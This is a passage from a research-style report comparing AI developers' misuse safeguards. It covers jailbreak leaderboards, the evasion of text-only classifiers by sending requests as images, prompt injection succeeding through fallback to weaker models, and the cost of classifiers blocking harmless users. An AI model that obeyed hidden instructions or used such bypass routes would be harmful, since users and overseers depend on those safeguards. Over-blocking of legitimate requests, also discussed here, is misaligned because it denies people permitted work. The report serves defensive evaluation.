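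Customers also have some control over monitoring. An AWS administrator can prohibit storage across an organisation, but staff then lose access to Fable unless the organisation has an exemption. Microsoft and Google may set different defaults and opt-outs from Amazon's.

### Batch jobs, fine-tuned models and third-party apps

No evidence supports the claim that Claude's batch endpoint, which lets a customer submit thousands of requests at once, has weaker blocking. Anthropic describes its real-time classifiers as applying to all traffic on Fable and Mythos, and its documentation lists no exception for batches. Avoiding delay would also be a poor reason to leave the classifiers out, since batch customers are not waiting for an immediate answer.

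Batch jobs on Anthropic's API can leave more evidence than ordinary requests. The batch feature requires Anthropic to store them for 29 days, even if the customer otherwise has zero retention. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where Anthropic is not supposed to hold the data, the API rejects new batches. Other companies may handle batches differently.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, can weaken the model's trained refusals. A separate classifier that reads only text would still work if the company kept it connected. A classifier that reads the model's internal signals might become less accurate, because fine-tuning could change those signals. These risks are a reason to test fine-tuned models, but they do not show that any company blocks less on them. Anthropic's rules for its API do not establish what other developers do.

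Safeguards can block requests made through apps that other companies build on Claude. The programmer whose assembly-line scheduling project Opus 4.7 blocked was using Cursor, a third-party coding tool. An app might let users get around these safeguards if its maker had trusted access and passed it on. For example, a security firm with Red Team Access could build a chatbot that wrote exploits for anyone who paid.

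Anthropic's rules let a member use the looser safeguards only for its own internal work, unless Anthropic separately approves a service or product for customers. A firm can apply to have its staff use Claude on a client's systems and deliver a finished report. It can also apply to offer a defensive product, such as a scanner, if customers can neither instruct the model nor see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model under the looser safeguards.

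A dishonest member could break these rules, and a classifier might not be able to tell whether a request came from the firm's own staff or from one of its customers. Stored traffic would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing a violation, for instance if an account approved for one company's internal work suddenly began testing dozens of other companies' systems.

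## Tests comparing companies and hazard domains

Company documents describe where classifiers should run, but tests are needed to show how well they work. A fair comparison between companies also requires testing every model with the same requests and attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, which the safety non-profit FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026. It covered seven flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and five hazard domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

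### How FAR.AI ran the tests

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half ask for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these to remove any with a legitimate use. The other half are less technical but make their harmful purpose clear.

The attacks combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) designed another 500. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, so none changed in response to a model's answers.

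Even 1,500 attacks were too many to try on every request, so the researchers narrowed them down in rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then kept the attacks that worked on at least half of a set of 24. Finally, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 54 (75%). An attack that got answers to 60 of the cyber requests and 40 of the chemical ones would therefore count only for cyber.

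An AI model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
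| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The seventh model, Grok 4.3, was the predecessor of Grok 4.5.

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

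FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It gives $58 as the price of an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, including seven about radiological or nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. When asked to judge the requests instead of answering them, all four models rated almost every one as harmful, so Grok's harmful answers were mostly not caused by a failure to recognise danger.

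### Why a zero gives only a lower bound

Finding no universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks on Fable 5 all failed, the researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks would work. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to succeed. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs at least about $14,200.

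The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no successful attack to find. The bound depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If they had tried 10,000 and all had failed, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same model. The bound also assumes a random search through these techniques, so an attacker with a better method might spend much less.

The 75% threshold also excludes partial successes. An attack that drew answers to half of the biology requests could be useful to someone, but it would not be counted. This may explain why the results appear to conflict with a test by the technology company Cisco, described in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%, and no model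 resisted completely. A model that answered a tenth of the requests would fail Cisco's standard of full resistance but could still have no universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's standard.

### Uneven protection between hazards

The two Grok models are the clearest case of a company improving protection against one hazard and not the others. Ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Testing only biology would have made the new model seem much better protected overall.

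A filter aimed at biology is a likely explanation. Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak and measured how often each company's API rejected them before the model began to answer. The table shows the average results across their two sets of requests and, for the two weaker models, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Hazard domain | Fable 5 rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro cost | Grok 4.5 rejected | Grok 4.5 cost |
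|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | Above $14,200 | 82% | Above $14,200 |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google and xAI evidently had some safeguard that stopped most biology requests. Neither company's API rejected any cyber requests in this test, and both models had universal cyber jailbreaks. Fable 5's API rejected every request, including those about nuclear weapons and explosives, two hazards Anthropic had not named when it announced the model's classifiers.

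A low rejection rate does not always mean weak protection. OpenAI's API let through nearly all of the chemical and explosives requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in either domain. The rates don't count refusals that the model writes itself, and those refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks. Grok's API rejected 39% of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break, so a partial filter may achieve little.

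The costs in the table assume an attacker who tries each attack on a few requests and then confirms the promising ones, and they include a correction for near-duplicates. Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, which makes cyber its cheapest domain. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had jailbreaks. The same company's model looks weakest under either method, but the order of the hazards can reverse.

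### Errors in the grading

Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the automatic grader by labelling 600 answers. The grader agreed with their labels on 89% of them. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published jailbreak counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The misses matter most in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. If it missed them at random, an attack that got useful answers to all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the threshold of 54. The misses are probably not random, because some attacks passed the threshold for explosives even though the grader missed 27% of the successes there. Still, the misses make it less certain that Grok 4.5 had no biology jailbreaks. The API rejections are better evidence of protection in biology because they don't depend on the grader.

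Grading errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The red-teamers read 100 responses to attacks from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

### What the comparison leaves out

FAR.AI sent its attacks to flagship models through each company's own API, as ordinary chat messages. The results therefore provide little evidence about small models, partner clouds or agents that use software tools.

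The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. These attacks can work well against the best-protected models, but searching for one for each of hundreds of requests would have cost too much. In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head describes the test as a minimum that any deployed model ought to pass.

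No one checked whether the jailbroken answers were correct, either. Disguised requests had made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. They doubt that any such loss would change the ranking, because the gaps are so large. That seems right for a ranking of safeguards, though a ranking of danger would also have to consider what each model can do once jailbroken.

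A model that refused every request would get a perfect result on FAR.AI's test, and Fable 5 was still blocking nearly all biology questions when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. The results therefore cannot show whether the narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August is equally hard to beat.

A newer index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the first. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any classifiers, since an attacker running an open-weight model could leave the classifiers off.

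A model's safeguards can also change after release while its name stays the same. The biosecurity group SecureBio repeatedly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). Most results barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. FAR.AI tested each model within a single week, so its results can go out of date while a model is still on sale.

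FAR.AI is also not entirely independent of the industry it ranks. As Gleave discloses, it tests unreleased models for AI developers.

### The Minimal Standard and later rankings

FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, and no known or easily found version of the tested attacks may reliably produce usable help with the five hazards. Every weakness FAR.AI found involves a class of attack that other developers already defend against. Its recommendations include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, screening inputs and outputs separately, and testing combinations of attacks.

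A model that passes may still be insecure, since the standard omits many attacks and hazards. Failing is more informative, because it means outsiders can break the model in ways that its competitors have learned to prevent. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI services they buy to meet the standard.

The standard also makes it harder for companies to excuse weak safeguards by pointing to equally weak rivals. The best-protected rivals set the minimum, so it should rise as their defences improve.

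Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so they could correct mistakes. Google and xAI do not appear to have replied publicly, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published results for their newer models.

In August, the security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own table, according to its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). In a later version of the table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third, ahead of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. xAI may have improved its safeguards considerably. But Claude Sonnet 5 ranks first, although its biology filters are narrower than Fable's, so F5's ranking probably depends largely on other kinds of attack.

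Gray Swan tests chemical and biological requests separately. Its figures for three models released in November are the chances that a single attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Attacks on all three models succeeded slightly more often for biology than for chemistry, the opposite of what FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Biology is therefore not the better-protected domain in every test. The contrast with FAR.AI's results does not show that biology safeguards have weakened, because the two organisations used different requests and attacks and counted success differently.

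### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has seen the same unevenness. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including the strongest. The institute's experts can spend hours developing an attack on one system, whereas FAR.AI used fixed attacks.

The institute measures robustness by how long an expert takes to get past a system's safeguards. On one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on 98% of biological misuse requests. On another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89%. This roughly fortyfold increase in time comes from comparing only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains.

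Protection outside biology was usually much weaker. The institute's Xander Davies gives figures of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (summary of Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). According to the institute, the difference arises because companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for a single kind of misuse, and because subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Even within a single category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

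The differences between systems came mostly from how much work a company had put into its defences and which models it chose to protect. In Davies's data, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a company can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

Open-weight models were the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals. Some are easy to break even without such changes. In May 2026, FAR.AI got past the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain it tested (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without modification.

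The institute did not set out to rank developers, and its report does not name the two systems in the fortyfold comparison. Future comparisons may also have less evidence to draw on. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies whose models did best in FAR.AI's tests.

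### Requests that arrive as images

A classifier can also miss requests about a hazard it covers if they arrive in a form it cannot read. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with three publicly available classifiers that screen requests before a model sees them. Two read only text, and the third also reads images. The researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests once as text and once as a picture of the same words, with no other disguise.

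| Classifier | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The text-only classifiers didn't misjudge the pictures. They never received them, so they passed harmless pictures and harmful ones alike.

How much harm this does depends on the model behind the classifier. One tested model refused most of the requests by itself, and only 6% of the image requests succeeded without a classifier. Another, Pixtral 12B, was much more compliant, and 60% of the image requests succeeded without a classifier. The text-only classifiers left that figure essentially unchanged, at 59% and 61%, while the one that reads images cut it to 2%.

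The experiment tested open classifiers guarding fairly small open-weight models, so it does not show that any large company's system has the same weakness. Some of FAR.AI's attacks turned text into images, and none of its attacks was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is indirect evidence that those two systems can handle requests in images.

Zhang and colleagues note that safety tests usually count refusals without recording what produced them. In one comparison, a model guarded by the image-reading classifier refused 100 of 100 image requests, 99 of which the classifier itself had blocked. The same model guarded by a text-only classifier refused 91, but that classifier blocked none, so the model made all 91 refusals. Counting only refusals would make the two set-ups look almost equally safe.

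Testers can also make a classifier look better than it is. WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30% of requests that attackers had disguised in text. It blocked 98% when the researchers let it read the undisguised requests, which a classifier in real use would never see. The researchers found that several publicly released testing tools are structured in a way that makes this mistake easy.

Testing a system with its classifiers switched off can reveal weaknesses that tests of the finished product miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from the weeks before the model's November launch. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same condition. An attacker who got past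 the classifiers would therefore have faced few refusals from the model itself. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

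## Tests of weaker models and of fallback to them

FAR.AI compared only flagship models, so its results don't show whether cheaper and older models are easier to misuse. This also matters to flagship users, because some companies send certain requests to a weaker model.

### OpenAI's smaller models in 2025

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes an early comparison in which journalists tried a single jailbreak on five OpenAI models. They asked a harmless question, added the jailbreak prompt, and then asked something the model would normally refuse, such as how to make a dangerous poison or defraud a bank.

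| Model | Place in OpenAI's range | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Flagship | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | Faster, cheaper version of GPT-5 | 49% |
| o4-mini | Older small model | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight models | 243 of 250 tests (97%) |

Twenty tests are too few to show that GPT-5 was immune. But a model as easy to trick as GPT-5-mini would have had less than one chance in 500,000 of refusing all twenty times, so GPT-5 was harder to trick. Age can't explain the difference, because the two models belong to the same generation.

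The cause is less clear. The journalists counted harmful answers, and that count can't separate weak trained refusals from missing classifiers.

ChatGPT automatically switched free users from GPT-5 to the weaker GPT-5-mini after 10 messages in five hours, and Plus subscribers after 160 messages in three hours. Someone whose jailbreak failed on GPT-5 could keep sending messages until they reached GPT-5-mini.

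The same prompt failed on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. This is weak evidence that those models were safer, since a different prompt might have worked. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for later versions of Gemini and Grok the following summer.

The success rates may also overstate how useful the answers were. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

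OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. Its later flagships did well in FAR.AI's tests, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the NBC News test on its newer small models. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) records reports from July 2026 that chatbots including ChatGPT still gave such instructions. Its AI-written summary leaves out which ChatGPT model answered, so it is little evidence about small models. The open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because OpenAI can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

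### Anthropic's range in 2026

Anthropic's figures from October 2026 cover its whole range of models, from Haiku to Mythos. Anthropic gave each model 61 forbidden cybersecurity requests, such as to write malicious software, ten times each. In a second test, it gave the models control of a computer and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and spreading harmful content. It ran both tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

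| Model | Released | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

In these tests, a model's age mattered more than its size. The small Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5 on both tests. The year-old Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was about 18 percentage points lower than its successor's on coding requests and 24 points lower on computer tasks.

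Haiku 5.5 achieved this while still helping with sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic also gave the models 61 of these requests, and Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of them, compared with 88.7% for Haiku 4.5.

Differences of a few points among the newer models mean little. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of harmful coding requests, about two points more than in an October test of the same design. Anthropic regularly updates its tests, which could account for the change.

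Newer models are not always safer, either. In a broader test across 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests sent through the API, compared with 96.9% for the older Fable 5. On Anthropic's own chat app, where the company gives the model standing safety instructions, Fable 5.1 reached 99.5%. The difference between the app and the API was therefore larger than the difference between the two models. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

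### Hidden instructions

A model's age made an even larger difference in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an email might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's private messages. If the attack works, the agent obeys the hidden text as though the user had written it.

On a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 83.2% chance of success against Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against Haiku 5.5. Model tier still mattered, since the chance against Opus 5.5 was 1.0%. Haiku 5.5's main remaining weakness was in tasks where it operates a computer through the screen, where the chance of success was 24.4%, compared with 0.2% on coding tasks.

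Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 but fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because attacks developed on older models may work poorly on newer ones until someone adapts them.

### Refusals and classifiers

The refusal rates above do not measure how strong a model's classifiers are. Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 might be about equally likely to refuse to write ransomware, but Fable 5.1 also has cyber classifiers, which Haiku 5.5 appears to lack.

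In biology, the gap in protection between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is probably wider than the gap in their refusals, because Anthropic required weapons filters only on Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic has tested its cyber classifiers separately. Those on Fable 5.1 recognised all or nearly all of the harmful cyber requests in the tests. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some requests to find flaws in compiled programs, perhaps partly because Anthropic lets Sonnet 5 users search for vulnerabilities. These tests show what the classifiers can recognise, but a determined attacker will also try to disguise the request.

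### An attacker with 400 turns

Anthropic tests resistance to such an attacker by simulating one with a language model that has no refusal training. The simulated attacker gets up to 400 turns to obtain help with a short hacking task. When the safeguards block it, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automated check then determines whether it completed the task.

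In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than the company's earlier public models. But most of the tasks were simple, and some required only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic warned that the tasks did not represent real cyber use and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. The test is therefore better evidence of which system is harder to break than of how often a real attack would succeed.

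The comparison with Opus 4.6 was also uneven, because that model had no automatic cyber blocking. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did have it, but were still easier to break than Fable 5.

Anthropic repeated the test for Fable 5.1 with a revised set of tasks, which included ransomware, data theft and attacks on known software flaws. It ran each model eight times to make the results more reliable. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5.

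Fable 5 also did well in outside tests by one of Anthropic's partners, which sent it single harmful requests about planning attacks, building exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. It did better than every other model the partner tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of harms. It describes four kinds of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, but their remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggested.

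In cybersecurity, then, Anthropic's strongest public model is probably harder to misuse than its older ones, so it matters what happens when Fable's classifiers send a request to an older model.

### Attacks that succeeded through fallback

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic included fallback to Opus 4.8 in its prompt-injection tests for the first time.

One test used 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The first version of Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.9%. In every successful attack by either version, the response came from Opus 4.8.

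The table compares responses from the fallback model with direct answers from Fable 5.1 in four tests. The fallback success rate for the stronger coding attacker and both browser success rates are estimates calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

| Test | Share handled by fallback | Attack success through fallback | Attack success on Fable 5.1 directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
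| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser tasks | 16% | About 12% | About 0.9% |
| Gray Swan benchmark of existing attacks | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |

The two models faced different attacks in the first three rows, so Opus 4.8's much worse results do not by themselves show that it is much weaker than Fable 5.1. The classifiers sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8 and left the rest to Fable 5.1. The requests sent to Opus 4.8 probably contained many of the most dangerous hidden instructions.

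This selection effect could produce a large gap in failure rates even between identical models. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks would fool either model and trigger the classifier, while the other 40 would do neither. The classifier sends the 60 to the fallback model, which fails every time, and the main model answers the other 40 without failing.

Selection probably does not fully explain Fable 5.1's perfect record on requests it answered directly. Opus 5 and the older Fable 5 also had classifiers and fallback, but the stronger attacker still succeeded on requests they answered directly. Fable 5.1's record may reflect some real improvement, but its classifiers may also have sent different requests to the fallback model than theirs did. A better comparison would send the same attacks to Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with the classifiers switched off.

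The way testers developed the attacks could also have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the version just before Opus 4.8. In the browser test, 20 of the 29 successful attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, though it handled only 11% of the attempts. One succeeded against Opus 5, which took over requests flagged for biology.

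The last row shows that fallback does not always make a system weaker. On Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks, Fable 5.1 and its fallback model were about equally robust. Fable 5 gave a similar result, although it passed 60% of its requests to a fallback model.

### What this means for users

The hidden instructions worked, whatever caused the gap. Opus 4.8 could have done most of the work for a programmer who chose Fable 5.1 for a legitimate but suspicious-looking project. The attack would then have succeeded if Opus 4.8 obeyed the hidden instructions.

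In the same coding test, the stronger attacker succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against the cheaper Sonnet 5, compared with 56.9% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes the gap between the two models with the first attacker almost entirely to fallback, since Sonnet 5 passed none of its requests to another model.

If Anthropic had blocked the flagged requests instead of passing them to a weaker model, none of the coding attacks would have succeeded. But the agent would have stopped working on 64% of requests in the stronger attacker's test. Real projects would trigger the classifiers less often, because attackers had filled this test with hidden instructions.

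A less disruptive solution is to check the material an agent reads before it acts, as Anthropic's prompt-injection probes do. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.8%, the lowest rate among the four models tested and slightly below Sonnet 5's 15.8%. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

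The test also gave attackers unusual advantages by letting them practise on the scenarios used to score them and make hundreds of attempts, which a real attacker might not be able to do unnoticed. The 56.9% figure is therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how often users will suffer such attacks.

### When the user is the attacker

Fallback is less worrying when the user is the one trying to cause harm. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 for an exploit may get an answer from Opus 4.8, but they could have asked Opus 4.8 directly. Fable's classifiers triggered consistently across Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

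A weaker model gives no such protection against prompt injection. Forwarding a user's private emails takes little skill, so a less capable agent can do as much damage as a more capable one.

Fallback can produce harmful answers that the stronger model would not have given. Anthropic simulated about 720 test sessions for each model and found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 without it, partly because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that these weaker models are less able to help with anything dangerous, and that most lapses at these low scores involved only slight help.

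The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, calls the safety mechanism the weakest link in the combined system, but accepts that Anthropic intended heavy fallback on tasks that look like hacking. Calling it the weakest link fits the coding results but is too broad, because fallback made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark and a malicious user gains nothing from being sent to a model that is already on sale.

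Fable 5.2 still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 in November, so it may have the same weakness. The September figures apply to Fable 5.1 and its classifiers, so they don't measure how large the weakness would be in Fable 5.2.

An attacker can also deliberately use a weaker model alongside a stronger one, as Jones and colleagues showed with earlier models. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, got no working exploits from that model alone but got four when it also used a weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the attacker already had. Running the same tasks on the weaker model alone would test this directly.

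## What broader coverage costs users and developers

Broader classifiers would stop more attacks but also interrupt more people who mean no harm. A prototype Anthropic tested in 2025 would have refused about 44% of the traffic on its chat app. Developers have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block.

### One million requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

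The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

where *h* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. In the example, the result is 0.9%. Catching every harmful request would raise it only to 1.0%, because the 10,000 mistakes would remain.

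The table compares this classifier with two invented alternatives.

| Classifier | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Larger safety margin: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |
| More accurate: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 5 |

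The larger safety margin stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones. A company might accept that if the four requests could help someone make a pandemic virus, but probably not if they were requests for scam emails. If the model were too weak to help with the virus, the larger margin would block those 40,000 legitimate requests for almost no benefit.

### How often Fable's classifiers intervene

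When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early data. This figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, and it averages over very different users. A virologist would have seen fallbacks often, because Fable 5 then handed off most biology and chemistry requests, while someone writing advertisements might never have seen one.

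Long tasks are much more likely than short ones to trigger a classifier. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on rebuilding existing programs from their compiled versions and documentation. The fallback model handled fewer than 1% of the turns, but 72% of the runs included at least one such turn. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of triggering a classifier, a task of 130 turns would have about a 73% chance of triggering one at least once. Ordinary programming may be interrupted less often than this test, because the cyber classifiers screen for compiled programs.

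Anthropic has since reduced the number of interventions. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. It expected a similar fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

The 60% reduction comes from both better accuracy and a rule change. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so some requests that it used to block on purpose are now allowed.

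Fable users still face more mistaken blocks than users of Anthropic's cheaper models. Anthropic used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of real security-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose a larger safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

### Lower benchmark scores

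Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores estimates how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement and system card that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks. Fable 5.1 ran with its production safeguards on, so a fallback model took over when a classifier intervened.

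The 5.1-point difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

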